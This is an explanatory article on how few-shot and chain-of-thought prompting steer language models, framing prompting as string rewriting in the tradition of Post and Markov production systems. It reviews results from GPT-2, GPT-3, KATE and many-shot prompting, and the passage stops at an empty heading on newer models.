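# Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting as early ways to steer language models

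## How a prompt changes what a language model writes

Few-shot prompting and chain-of-thought prompting are two ways to get better answers from a language model by changing only the text it is given. A language model is a neural network that takes a text, the prompt, and generates more text, the completion. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved examples of a task, called demonstrations, before the question. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out reasoning steps before the final answer, either by including such steps in the demonstrations or by adding a phrase that asks for them. Researchers developed both methods between 2020 and 2023, along with related ones such as giving the model an instruction or an expert role. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes all of these methods as ways of rewriting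 the input string, usually by adding text, that make good completions more likely.

### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built that vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which gives frequent character sequences their own tokens and spells rare ones out of smaller pieces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network (1.5 billion of them in GPT-2). Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a large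 body of text.

The probability of a whole completion is a product of such next-token probabilities. If X is the prompt and the completion Y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | X, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Xiao and Zhu (2026), in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write the same quantity as a sum of logarithms, which is easier to compute with, since a product of several hundred numbers below 1 becomes extremely small. The prompt appears in every factor, so a change to it can alter the probability of every token that follows. The tokens already generated appear there too. A sentence early in the completion can therefore change the answer at the end of it.

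A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This may not find the completion with the highest total probability, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Temperature 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and higher values make improbable tokens more likely to be chosen. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used temperature 0 when a model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, because at temperature 0 all hundred guesses would be the same. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, used greedy decoding throughout, so that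 a given prompt always produced the same answer.

A prompt's length is also limited, because the prompt and the completion must together fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. GPT-2's window held 1,024 tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced its successor, GPT-3, whose window held 2,048 tokens, enough for between 10 and 100 demonstrations of a typical task.

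### What it means to bias a model

Sumers and colleagues write that early prompting research "further biased" the model towards high-quality outputs. If X is the original prompt and X′ is the prompt with text added, the model computes P(Y | X′) instead of P(Y | X). In this sense, the added text biases the model towards good outputs if good completions have a larger share of the new distribution than of the old one. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while the added text is in the prompt.

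In an invented example, the prompt is "Q: Tom has 3 bags with 4 apples in each. How many apples does he have?" For simplicity, suppose that "Q:", "A:" and each number are single tokens. The model's training text contained many worksheets in which one question follows another, so the most likely next token is "Q:", with probability 0.70, while "A:" has probability 0.30. After "A:", the wrong answer 7 (from adding the numbers) is slightly more probable than the right answer 12. Now suppose someone puts a solved example before the question: "Q: Ann has 2 boxes with 5 pens in each. How many pens does she have? A: 10".

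| Invented probabilities | Question alone | Solved example added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "A:" comes next | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| "12" comes after "A:" | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| "7" comes after "A:" | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| The completion is "A: 12" | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 |

With sampling, the right completion would appear about 12 times in 100 without the example and 57 times in 100 with it. Greedy decoding never produces the right answer without the example, because it starts another question, but always produces it with the example. So a moderate shift in probability can look like a jump from failure to success in a test, or like no change at all if the most likely token stays the same.

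Most of the improvement in this example comes from the first row, where the added text makes the model more likely to answer at all. The rest comes from better multiplication, and an accuracy figure alone does not distinguish the two. The formula does not guarantee that added text helps, since an addition could just as well have moved probability towards 7. Only experiments can show which additions help and by how much.

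Real models show the same dependence on wording. Radford and colleagues reported the probabilities that GPT-2 gave to some of its own answers to trivia questions. It gave "Charles Darwin" a probability of 83.4% when asked who wrote the book on the origin of species, but 45.7% when asked who proposed evolution in 1859. A high probability also didn't guarantee a correct answer, as GPT-2 gave 70.6% to a wrong answer about the most common blood type in Sweden.

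### Task cues in GPT-2

In 2019, researchers usually built a language system by training it on labelled examples of one task. Radford and colleagues observed that a general system has to model P(output | input, task), since the same input calls for different outputs in different tasks, and that the task can be written as text. They also noted that ordinary web pages contain tasks people have already carried out, such as a French sentence beside its English translation. A model that predicts such pages well has to predict the translation. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents, with no labelled tasks, and then tried to get it to do particular tasks through the wording of its input alone. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes the results as obtained "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way".

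For summaries, the cue was "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" that people often put before a summary of a long post. The researchers added it after a news article, let GPT-2 generate 100 tokens and kept the first three sentences. They scored these with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. The average score was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it. The weights and the articles were the same in both conditions, so the difference shows that the cue biased the model's output. The summaries were still poor. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and copying its first three scored 31.55. GPT-2's outputs looked like summaries but often got details wrong, such as how many cars had been in a crash.

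The other cues had similar results. To have GPT-2 answer questions about a document, the researchers gave it the document, the conversation so far and a final "A:". On CoQA, a test of this task, GPT-2 scored 55 on F1 (a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with the correct answer), which matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. Humans score about 89. GPT-2 sometimes relied on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document. For translation, the prompt listed pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with an English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from English to French. From French to English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The researchers had still not expected GPT-2 to translate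 this well, because they had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with example question-and-answer pairs in the prompt. It answered 4.1% correctly, while systems that could look up documents managed 30 to 50%. They called GPT-2's performance without task training "still far from use-able". A year later, Brown and colleagues cited the 4% on Natural Questions and a score of 55 on CoQA, by then more than 35 points behind the best system, as evidence that the approach needed substantial improvement. They also noticed confusion in the terminology. The GPT-2 paper uses "zero-shot" for all of these tests, although the translation and trivia prompts contained demonstrations. In the terms that later became standard, "TL;DR:" is zero-shot prompting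 and the translation prompt is few-shot prompting.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and kinds of model

The main alternative to prompting was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task and produced most of the best scores at the time. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which prompting leaves fixed. Brown and colleagues wrote that it typically needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. They warned that a model trained on such a narrow set may pick up accidental regularities in it and do worse on anything different. Few-shot prompting needs only as many examples as fit in the context window, but they acknowledged that its results had so far been much worse. They expected larger models to close the gap, and tested this with GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

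Prompting and fine-tuning can be combined, and most of the models that people now prompt have already had some fine-tuning. A base model, such as GPT-2 or the original GPT-3, has been trained only to predict text. Given a bare question, it may well continue with more questions, as the worksheet model did above. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable responses. According to Xiao and Zhu, this training typically uses tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, sometimes fewer, compared with billions or trillions of tokens in the original training. It makes the model more likely to do what a request asks, even in tasks that were absent from the tuning data. A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek's R1, has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't request one.

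Interpreting a prompting experiment requires knowing which kind of model it used, because the same added sentence changes a different starting distribution in each kind. A demonstration can show a base model that an answer should follow the question, but an instruction-tuned model would have answered anyway. A reasoning model already reasons in steps without being asked. Kojima and colleagues tested 17 models, including both base and instruction-tuned ones, but most of their main results come from a single model, text-davinci-002, which is an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

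### The tests

Researchers measure a prompt's effect with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Three benchmarks appear repeatedly in papers on prompting.

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school math problems, written by people, that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2021. Roughly 7,500 are for training and the rest are for testing (Kojima and colleagues count 1,319 test questions). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and the solver must find how many each person eats if 16 people share them equally. The four batches make 96 cookies, so each person eats 6.

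The problems come with solutions written in ordinary sentences. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 6 billion parameters on the full solutions, it solved 20.6% of the test problems, compared with 5.2% when they fine-tuned it on the final answers alone. By extending the trend across model sizes, they also estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% with fine-tuning alone, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. Far smaller models have since passed 80%, but the test seemed that hard just before chain-of-thought prompting appeared.

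MultiArith is easier. Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, collected its 600 problems from a website of school worksheets, 100 for each of six combinations of two operations, such as addition followed by subtraction. Every number in a problem is needed for its solution. In a typical one, Adam buys 2 boxes of chocolate candy and 5 boxes of caramel candy, with 4 pieces in each box, which makes 28 pieces. In a test where neither system had trained on problems with the same pair of operations, the system Roy and Roth designed for such problems solved 45.2% of them, and an earlier system based on equation templates solved 2.3%.

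BIG-Bench Hard covers more than arithmetic. Suzgun and colleagues
 chose its 23 tasks in 2022 from BIG-Bench, which has 204 tasks from 450 authors, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They dropped tasks with too few examples or no simple way of marking answers, and then every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). One of the remaining tasks is about tracking objects. For example, Alice has a green ball, Bob a purple one and Claire a blue one. Bob and Alice swap, then Claire and Bob, then Bob and Alice again. The model has to work out which ball Bob has at the end, and the correct answer is the purple one. Some papers count 27 tasks because they list versions with different numbers of objects separately, as *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level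 Self-Discover* (2025) explains. In that form the benchmark has 6,511 questions, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

Suzgun and colleagues kept tasks on which the models of 2022 did badly when asked directly, so a new prompting method had plenty of room to improve the score. Guessing also raises scores more on these tasks than on the arithmetic tests. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) counts 8 tasks with only two possible answers and 5 more with at most five. Kazemi and colleagues report that by early 2025 the leading models scored above 90% on the original tasks, and developers had stopped including the benchmark in their reports on new models. They replaced every task with a harder one of the same type. On the new set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These averages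 are harmonic means, which give heavy weight to a model's worst tasks.

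## Productions: prompting described as string rewriting

Sumers and colleagues describe prompting in terms of production systems, which are sets of rules for changing strings of symbols. The logician Emil Post devised these systems between 1919 and 1921 and first published them in full in 1943. He wanted to treat logical proof as the manipulation of strings, without relying on what the symbols mean. Other researchers later turned his rules into algorithms, and then into programs that respond to their surroundings. Sumers and colleagues argue that prompting methods have developed through the same stages.

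### Rules for rewriting strings

A production is a rule for getting one string from another. Post's original productions could also combine several strings, according to *The prehistory of generative grammar and Chomsky's debt to Emil Post*. Each consisted of one or more templates for strings already on a list, followed by a template for a new string to add. The templates mixed fixed symbols with variables, which could stand for any string. Modus ponens, the rule of logic that infers "q" from "if p then q" and "p", becomes

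(P₁ ⊃ P₂), P₁ produce P₂

where ⊃ is the symbol for "if … then". If the list contains "(rain ⊃ wet)" and "rain", the production adds "wet". Someone who had no idea what rain was could apply it correctly by comparing symbols.

Post showed that much simpler rules have the same power. Post (1944), in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems*, used only rules of the form "gP produces Pg′", which delete a fixed string g from the front and attach another fixed string g′ at the end. For example, "b1bP produces P1bb1" turns b1bb into b1bb1. Post (1947), in *Recursive Unsolvability of a Problem of Thue*, used rules of the form "PAQ produces PBQ", which replace one fixed string with another wherever it occurs. Sumers and colleagues write this last form as

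XYZ → XWZ

Here Y and W are fixed, while X and Z are whatever text is on either side. If Y is "colour" and W is "color", the rule rewrites "my colour TV" as "my color TV". If Y is empty, the rule only inserts W. Most prompting methods from 2020 to 2023 are insertions of this kind.

### From a set of rules to an algorithm

A set of productions determines which strings a person can reach from a given start, but not which one to go to next. *The prehistory of generative grammar* illustrates this with two rules that generate the Fibonacci numbers, written as rows of 1s. The starting string is AB1, and the rules are

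AP₁BP₂ → AP₂BP₁P₂

AP₁BP₂ → P₁

Repeated use of the first rule gives A1B1, then A1B11, then A11B111. Either rule can be applied next. The second yields 11, the number 2, and ends the process. The first yields A111B11111, from which the second can extract 111, the number 3. The rules therefore define the set 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on without computing any particular member.

An algorithm also needs control flow, a procedure for choosing the next production and deciding when to stop. The Russian mathematician A. A. Markov supplied one in 1947. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Normal algorithm* defines a Markov algorithm as an ordered list of productions, some marked as final. Each step applies the first production on the list whose left side occurs in the string, replacing the leftmost occurrence. The process ends after a final production is applied or when no production applies.

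Sumers and colleagues give an example that divides a number by 5. The number is a row of strokes, and an arrow with a dot marks a final production:

```
Rule 1:   *|||||  →   |*
Rule 2:   *       →•  *
Rule 3:           →   *
```

The left side of rule 3 is the empty string, which occurs in every string, first of all at the very beginning. Dividing 11 goes as follows:

```
Start     |||||||||||      11 strokes, no star
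Rule 3    *|||||||||||     0 before the star, 11 after
Rule 1    |*||||||         1 before, 6 after
Rule 1    ||*|             2 before, 1 after
Rule 2    ||*|             stop
```

Rules 1 and 2 both need a star, so rule 3 first inserts one. Rule 1 then applies twice, each time removing five strokes from the right of the star and adding one to the left. Only one stroke now remains on the right, so rule 1 no longer applies, and rule 2 ends the process. The strokes on the left are the quotient and those on the right are the remainder, so the answer is 2 remainder 1. Each step can be checked once the star is in place, because five times the strokes on the left plus the strokes on the right must equal 11: 0 + 11, 5 + 6 and 10 + 1.

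Reordering the same three rules changes the result. With rule 2 above rule 1, the process would stop as soon as the star appeared, and the answer would be 0 remainder 11. With rule 3 at the top, it would insert stars forever. Lists of such rules, in the right order, can carry out any computation a computer can.

### From strings to conditions and actions

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought productions into psychology and AI, most prominently in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. They replaced the left side of the rule with a condition to test and the right side with an action to take. One of their examples is a thermostat:

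| Condition | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature above 70° and below 72° | Stop |
| Temperature below 32° | Call for repairs and turn on the electric heater |
| Temperature below 70° and furnace off | Turn on the furnace |
| Temperature above 72° and furnace on | Turn off the furnace |

At 65° with the furnace off, only the third rule applies. At 30° with the furnace off, the second and third both do, so this system, like Markov's, needs control flow. Davis and King call the choice between applicable rules "conflict resolution" in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a survey based on a 1977 article. They divide a production system into a set of rules, a data base that the rules read and change, and an interpreter that selects a rule and carries it out. Newell and Simon suspected that human thought is organized this way but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

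Davis and King also point out that a production system stores everything about its current state in the data base. A rule can affect later rules only by leaving something there. Language models have a similar property. Sumers and colleagues call them "stateless", meaning that they retain nothing from one call to the next. Anything an earlier step contributes to a later one has to be in the text the model receives.

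### The argument about language models

Sumers and colleagues begin with text completion. If X is the prompt and Y the completion, the model turns X into the longer string XY, which they write as the production X → XY. This rule is narrower than the older form, XYZ → XWZ, because it adds text only at the end. Models such as BERT, which fill gaps inside a text, are closer to the older form. Sumers and colleagues also allow for the variant X → Y, in which the completion replaces the prompt.

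A prompt usually has many possible completions. "I went to the" could continue with "market" or "beach", and each continuation Yᵢ gives a separate production X → XYᵢ. Post left choices like this open, and Markov settled them with a fixed order. A language model assigns each completion a probability, P(Yᵢ | X), and a call to the model draws one of them. Sumers and colleagues therefore describe language models as "probabilistic production systems" and write a call with a wavy arrow, X ⇝ XY. The probabilities replace Markov's ordering, since they determine which productions are likely for a given prompt. There are too many productions to list. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a single prompt has about 2.5 billion possible two-token completions.

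The argument then treats adding text to the input before the model runs as a production too, because it changes one string into another. A Markov algorithm needs only one rule to add text at the front. *Markov (or normal) algorithms*, lecture notes for a 2014 course taught by Nick Cercone, gives this rule as a final production with an empty left side and the new text on the right. The rule has to be final because otherwise the algorithm would keep adding the text forever.

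Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of a news article. In Cercone's notes, adding text to the end of a string takes three rules. The last rule applies first and places a marker at the front of the string. The top rule then moves the marker past one character at a time. When no characters remain to its right, the middle rule replaces the marker with the new text and ends the rewriting. If the top two rules were swapped, the marker would never move, and "TL;DR:" would end up before the article.

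If both the added text and the model's completion are productions, then a prompting method is a sequence of productions. This follows largely from the definitions, because any operation that turns one string into another counts as a production. This description is useful in practice because it gives a common notation for methods that papers had described in different terms.

### The zero-shot and few-shot sequences

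In this notation, Q is a question and A an answer. Zero-shot prompting consists of one call to the model:

Q ⇝ Q A

Few-shot prompting puts another production before the call. With two demonstrations, the sequence is

Q → Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q ⇝ Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q A

The question about Tom's apples can serve as Q again, this time with two invented demonstrations.

| Symbol | Text | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
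| Q₁ | Ann has 2 boxes with 5 pens in each. How many pens does she have? | The person designing the prompt |
| A₁ | 10 | The person designing the prompt |
| Q₂ | Ben has 4 trays with 6 eggs in each. How many eggs does he have? | The person designing the prompt |
| A₂ | 24 | The person designing the prompt |
| Q | Tom has 3 bags with 4 apples in each. How many apples does he have? | The user or the benchmark |
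| A | 12, if the model gets it right | The model |

The first production puts Ann's and Ben's questions, with their answers, in front of Tom's question. It would put the same two demonstrations in front of a question about Mary's marbles. In Post's notation it would be "P produces Q₁A₁Q₂A₂P", where P is any question. The second production is the call to the model, which receives the whole string and continues it. The model may write 12, write 7, or go on to a fourth question about someone else. The final string still contains the demonstrations, so whoever reads the output has to pick out the part after Tom's question.

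The two arrows separate what a person controls from what the model contributes. The plain arrow marks a pre-processing production, which gives the same result every time and whose designer can read that result before sending it to the model. The wavy arrow marks a sampled production, whose result can differ between runs. Greedy decoding removes this variation, but the step still depends on the model's weights, and no one has written down a rule for it. The wavy arrow therefore suits any call to a model, whatever the temperature.

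The sequence also shows that the designer can bias the model through the pre-processing production, which determines the string that the sampled production starts from. The designer cannot control the sampled production directly. Wrong answers therefore remain possible, whereas in Post's logic "(p ⊃ q)" and "p" are guaranteed to yield "q".

Other rows of the paper's table have the same structure but different steps, such as adding a retrieved document before the call or asking the model to criticize its own answer afterwards.

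### Opaque rules and a learned prior

Sumers and colleagues concede that language models have a serious disadvantage compared with traditional production systems. People can read the rules of a traditional system one by one, whereas a language model consists of billions of parameters that the paper calls "uninterpretable". Its random sampling makes its behaviour still harder to analyse or control. Someone could trace a wrong remainder from the division algorithm to a faulty rule, but there is no such rule to find when a model answers 7 to the question about Tom's apples. Davis and King give the example of MYCIN, a program that could explain its own actions largely because it held its medical knowledge as separate productions.

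Readable rules don't always make a system predictable, however. In 1921 Post studied a system with just two rules for strings of 0s and 1s. If the string begins with 0, the system deletes its first three characters and adds 00 at the end. If it begins with 1, the system deletes the first three and adds 1101. From 10010 this gives 101101, then 1011101, then 11011101. Anyone can carry out these steps, but *The prehistory of generative grammar* reports that no known algorithm can predict, for every starting string, whether the process will stop. Even so, a reader can trace each result in this system back to particular rules, which isn't possible with a language model.

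Sumers and colleagues claim that language models have the advantage of a strong prior over completions. A prior is the set of probabilities that a model has learned from its training text, before anyone shows it examples of the task. In older systems, people had to supply such knowledge rule by rule. DENDRAL, a program for chemists, could handle a new class of compounds only after someone had added rules for it. According to Sumers and colleagues, AI researchers lost interest in large production systems because they needed many hand-written rules and because they worked only in domains that people could describe in logical terms, whereas language models accept any text.

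This prior also allows the few-shot production to be so short. The two demonstrations about pens and eggs don't explain how to multiply or what "in each" means. A hand-written system would need productions for both, and more for every other way of phrasing the question. A language model can use the demonstrations only if its training has already made suitable completions fairly probable. GPT-2 answered factual questions poorly even with example pairs in the prompt, which shows that a very weak sampled production can follow the same kind of pre-processing production.

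## Demonstrations: few-shot prompting

A demonstration can be worded exactly like a training example, and Brown and colleagues took most of theirs from benchmark training sets that other researchers had used for fine-tuning. But a demonstration does not change the model's weights, so it takes up space in the context window with every new question.

This prompt contains two demonstrations:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
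g!a.r/d e.n = garden
w.i n/t!e r = winter
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l =
```

The first and last lines come from the GPT-3 tests, and the two demonstrations are invented. The instruction is misleading, since the letters are already in order and only have stray characters between them. The demonstrations make this clear. They also show that the completion should be a single word, here "reciprocal". If D is the instruction, the production sequence is

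Q → D Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q ⇝ D Q₁ A₁ Q₂ A₂ Q A

### The GPT-3 experiments

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. The name GPT-3 usually refers to the largest. They tested every model with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as fitted into the 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. For each test question, they drew demonstrations at random and separated them with one or two line breaks. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so when a task had a separate development set, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best one for the final test.

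When a task called for a written answer, they generated it with beam search, which keeps several likely partial completions at each step (here four) instead of one. On multiple-choice tests GPT-3 did not write anything. The researchers computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the highest, after adjusting for length. On three tests they instead ranked the options by

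P(option | prompt) / P(option | "Answer:")

so that a common phrase would not win merely because it is common. With this kind of scoring, demonstrations can't help by getting the model to answer at all, which was their main effect in the invented example about Tom's apples.

| Test | No demonstration | One | Several | Best fine-tuned system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
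| WebQuestions (% correct) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| CoQA (F1) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| QuAC (F1) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (% correct) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

The result on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, attracted attention because the fine-tuned system in the last column could look up documents and GPT-3 could not. On CoQA, GPT-2 had scored 55. GPT-3 scored 81.5 without demonstrations and only 3.5 points more with them, so most of the improvement came from the better model. But on WebQuestions, demonstrations added 27.1 points. Brown and colleagues suggested that these questions, or the style of their answers, differ from GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adapt.

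LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the plain passage indicates that it ends after one more word, so a language model gives some probability to longer continuations. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with the plain passage to 86.4% when researchers rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved ones in front. With only one demonstration, it fell to 72.5%, perhaps because GPT-3 needed several examples to pick up the pattern. The format and the number of demonstrations both changed, so the 10-point rise can't be attributed to either alone.

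The benefit of demonstrations tended to grow with the size of the model. On LAMBADA, the fill-in-the-blank prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy with several demonstrations rose faster with size than accuracy with none, although the researchers warned against treating this average as a rigorous measure. They concluded that larger models are perhaps better at learning from context. Some of the results would also fit a simpler explanation, which is that seeing how to lay out an answer does little for a model that can't do the task. Even with demonstrations, the 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit additions only about half the time, while the largest model solved all of them.

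On some tasks, demonstrations hardly helped even GPT-3, the largest model. ANLI asks whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The seven smaller models scored about 33% on it, the same as guessing, and GPT-3 did somewhat better on the last of the test's three rounds. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 demonstrations, again no better than guessing, even though the researchers had tried several phrasings. Demonstrations added 1.3 points on the high school part of RACE, a set of middle and high school English exams, and 2.8 on QuAC, a set of student-teacher conversations. Brown and colleagues noted that many of these tasks involve comparing two pieces of text or going back over a long passage. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, and they conjectured that a model that uses the context on both sides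 of a word would do better.

### Memorized answers and familiar tasks

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, so it could have contained some of the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to remove them before training, but a bug left some of the overlap, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test item that shared a sequence of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the remaining items. They flagged more than half of the items on a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed. They flagged more than 90% of QuAC, for example, but in every case they inspected, the training text included the passage without the questions and answers.

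A few of GPT-3's scores looked more likely to be inflated by memorization. On Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to, GPT-3's developers found 132 of the 273 problems in the training text, and the score fell by 2.6% without them. They marked the result with an asterisk, and they left out several tests that the training text contained almost entirely. They acknowledged that the remaining problems might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorization. Memorization affects the scores more than the gains from demonstrations, since GPT-3 could recall a memorized answer with or without them.

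The scores also don't show whether GPT-3 learned a task from the demonstrations or recognized one it had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues wrote that their terms were "intended to remain agnostic" on this, and that the answer probably varies by task. The ability to translate must come from training, since 64 pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from. Their best candidates for tasks learned from the demonstrations were word puzzles like the one above, which are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. GPT-3 removed the stray characters correctly in 8.3% of cases with no demonstration, 45.4% with one and 67.2% with a hundred.

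That is a large gain, but the researchers used the same instruction for all five of their puzzles, including anagrams and words spelled backwards, so without demonstrations GPT-3 had to work out from a single string which puzzle it was facing. Some of the gain may come from demonstrations identifying a puzzle that GPT-3 already had the skill to solve. But even a hundred clear examples did not teach it to solve the backwards words. It got 0.44% of them right, compared with 0.09% with no demonstrations. Later experiments examined what demonstrations contribute by altering their content.

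### Choosing demonstrations by similarity

When demonstrations are chosen at random, a model's accuracy depends partly on which ones are drawn. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, drew five random sets of demonstrations for a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. GPT-3's accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.8% with four of the sets and 86.9% with the fifth. They also tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions from Natural Questions. It answered 46% correctly when the demonstrations were the ten training questions most similar to the one being asked, and 31% when they were the ten least similar.

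To measure similarity they used a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers, so that sentences with related meanings tend to get vectors close together. Their method, called KATE, works as follows:

1. The encoder converts every question xᵢ in a pool of solved examples into a vector vᵢ. This has to happen only once.
2. When a new question arrives, the encoder converts it into a vector v.
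3. A program scores each stored question by its closeness to the new one. The score is either −‖v − vᵢ‖, the negative of the distance between the vectors, or (v · vᵢ) / (‖v‖ ‖vᵢ‖), the cosine of the angle between them.
4. The program takes the k questions with the highest scores, adds their answers, and puts them before the new question, most similar first.
5. GPT-3 completes the resulting prompt.

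Steps 1 to 4 make up KATE's pre-processing production, which adds text that depends on the question P. A single template of fixed strings, like the previous section's few-shot production "P produces Q₁A₁Q₂A₂P", cannot express this. KATE's production is closer to the rules of Newell and Simon, in which the system inspects its input before acting. The arrow is still plain, because the same question, pool and encoder always produce the same prompt.

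The next table compares random demonstrations with similar ones, using the best of three encoders for each test. The last column shows results for a system that copied the answer to the most similar question in the pool, without using GPT-3.

| Test | Demonstrations | Random | Similar | Copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions (% correct) | 64 | 28.6 | 41.6 | 24.0 |
| WebQuestions (% correct) | 64 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 23.9 |
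| TriviaQA (% correct) | 10 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 26.2 |
| ToTTo, describing tables (BLEU) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 14.1 |

Similar demonstrations can clarify what kind of answer a question calls for, or supply the fact needed to answer it. One test question was where the Dewey decimal system came from. With random demonstrations, GPT-3 treated this as a question about a place and named the Library of Congress. KATE retrieved other questions about where something came from, such as the formula for the area of a circle, whose answer was Archimedes, and GPT-3 then answered "Melvil Dewey". Another test question was which city Zeus was the patron god of. One of the retrieved questions supplied the fact by mentioning the statue of Zeus at Olympia, and GPT-3 changed its answer from Athens to the correct one, Olympia.

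The copying column suggests that the second effect is common. Almost a quarter of the questions in Natural Questions had the same answer as their nearest neighbour in the pool, so part of KATE's 13-point gain probably comes from answers that were already in the prompt. Liu and colleagues emphasized that GPT-3 with similar demonstrations did far better than copying, and the table shows this on all four tests. But on a further set of film reviews, copying the majority label of the retrieved examples scored 92.5% with a suitable encoder, and adding GPT-3 raised the score only to 93.4%.

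The results also depended on the encoder. On TriviaQA, demonstrations chosen by an encoder without extra training on sentence comparison scored 57.5%, slightly worse than random ones. The order of the demonstrations made little difference, with five orders scoring between 41.6% and 42.8% on Natural Questions. A larger pool improved the results, and the full pool for that test held 79,000 solved questions. KATE avoids fine-tuning GPT-3 but loses one attraction of few-shot prompting, that a user needs only a handful of examples.

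### From dozens of demonstrations to thousands

The 2,048-token window limited these experiments. Liu and colleagues could fit 64 solved questions from Natural Questions into it, but TriviaQA's were longer, so they could use only ten. Later models had much larger windows, which allowed hundreds of demonstrations, a method known as many-shot prompting.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) tested prompts with up to almost 2,000 demonstrations on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models that accept images as well as text. They found substantial improvements on every dataset over prompts with fewer than 100 demonstrations. On many datasets, Gemini's scores rose log-linearly up to the largest number they tried, which means that multiplying the number of demonstrations by a fixed factor added a fixed number of points. If going from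 10 to 100 demonstrations adds 5 points, for instance, gaining another 5 takes 1,000 demonstrations.

Prompting with 2,000 solved examples takes about as much labelled data as a small fine-tuning run, and the model has to process all of it again for every new prompt. Jiang and colleagues reduced this processing by putting up to 50 questions into one prompt with the same demonstrations. Another option is to shorten the demonstrations. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) removed an average of 65.3% of the characters from the examples in one prompt for turning programming requests into logical formulas, and six models still produced the same formulas.

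### Demonstrations with newer models

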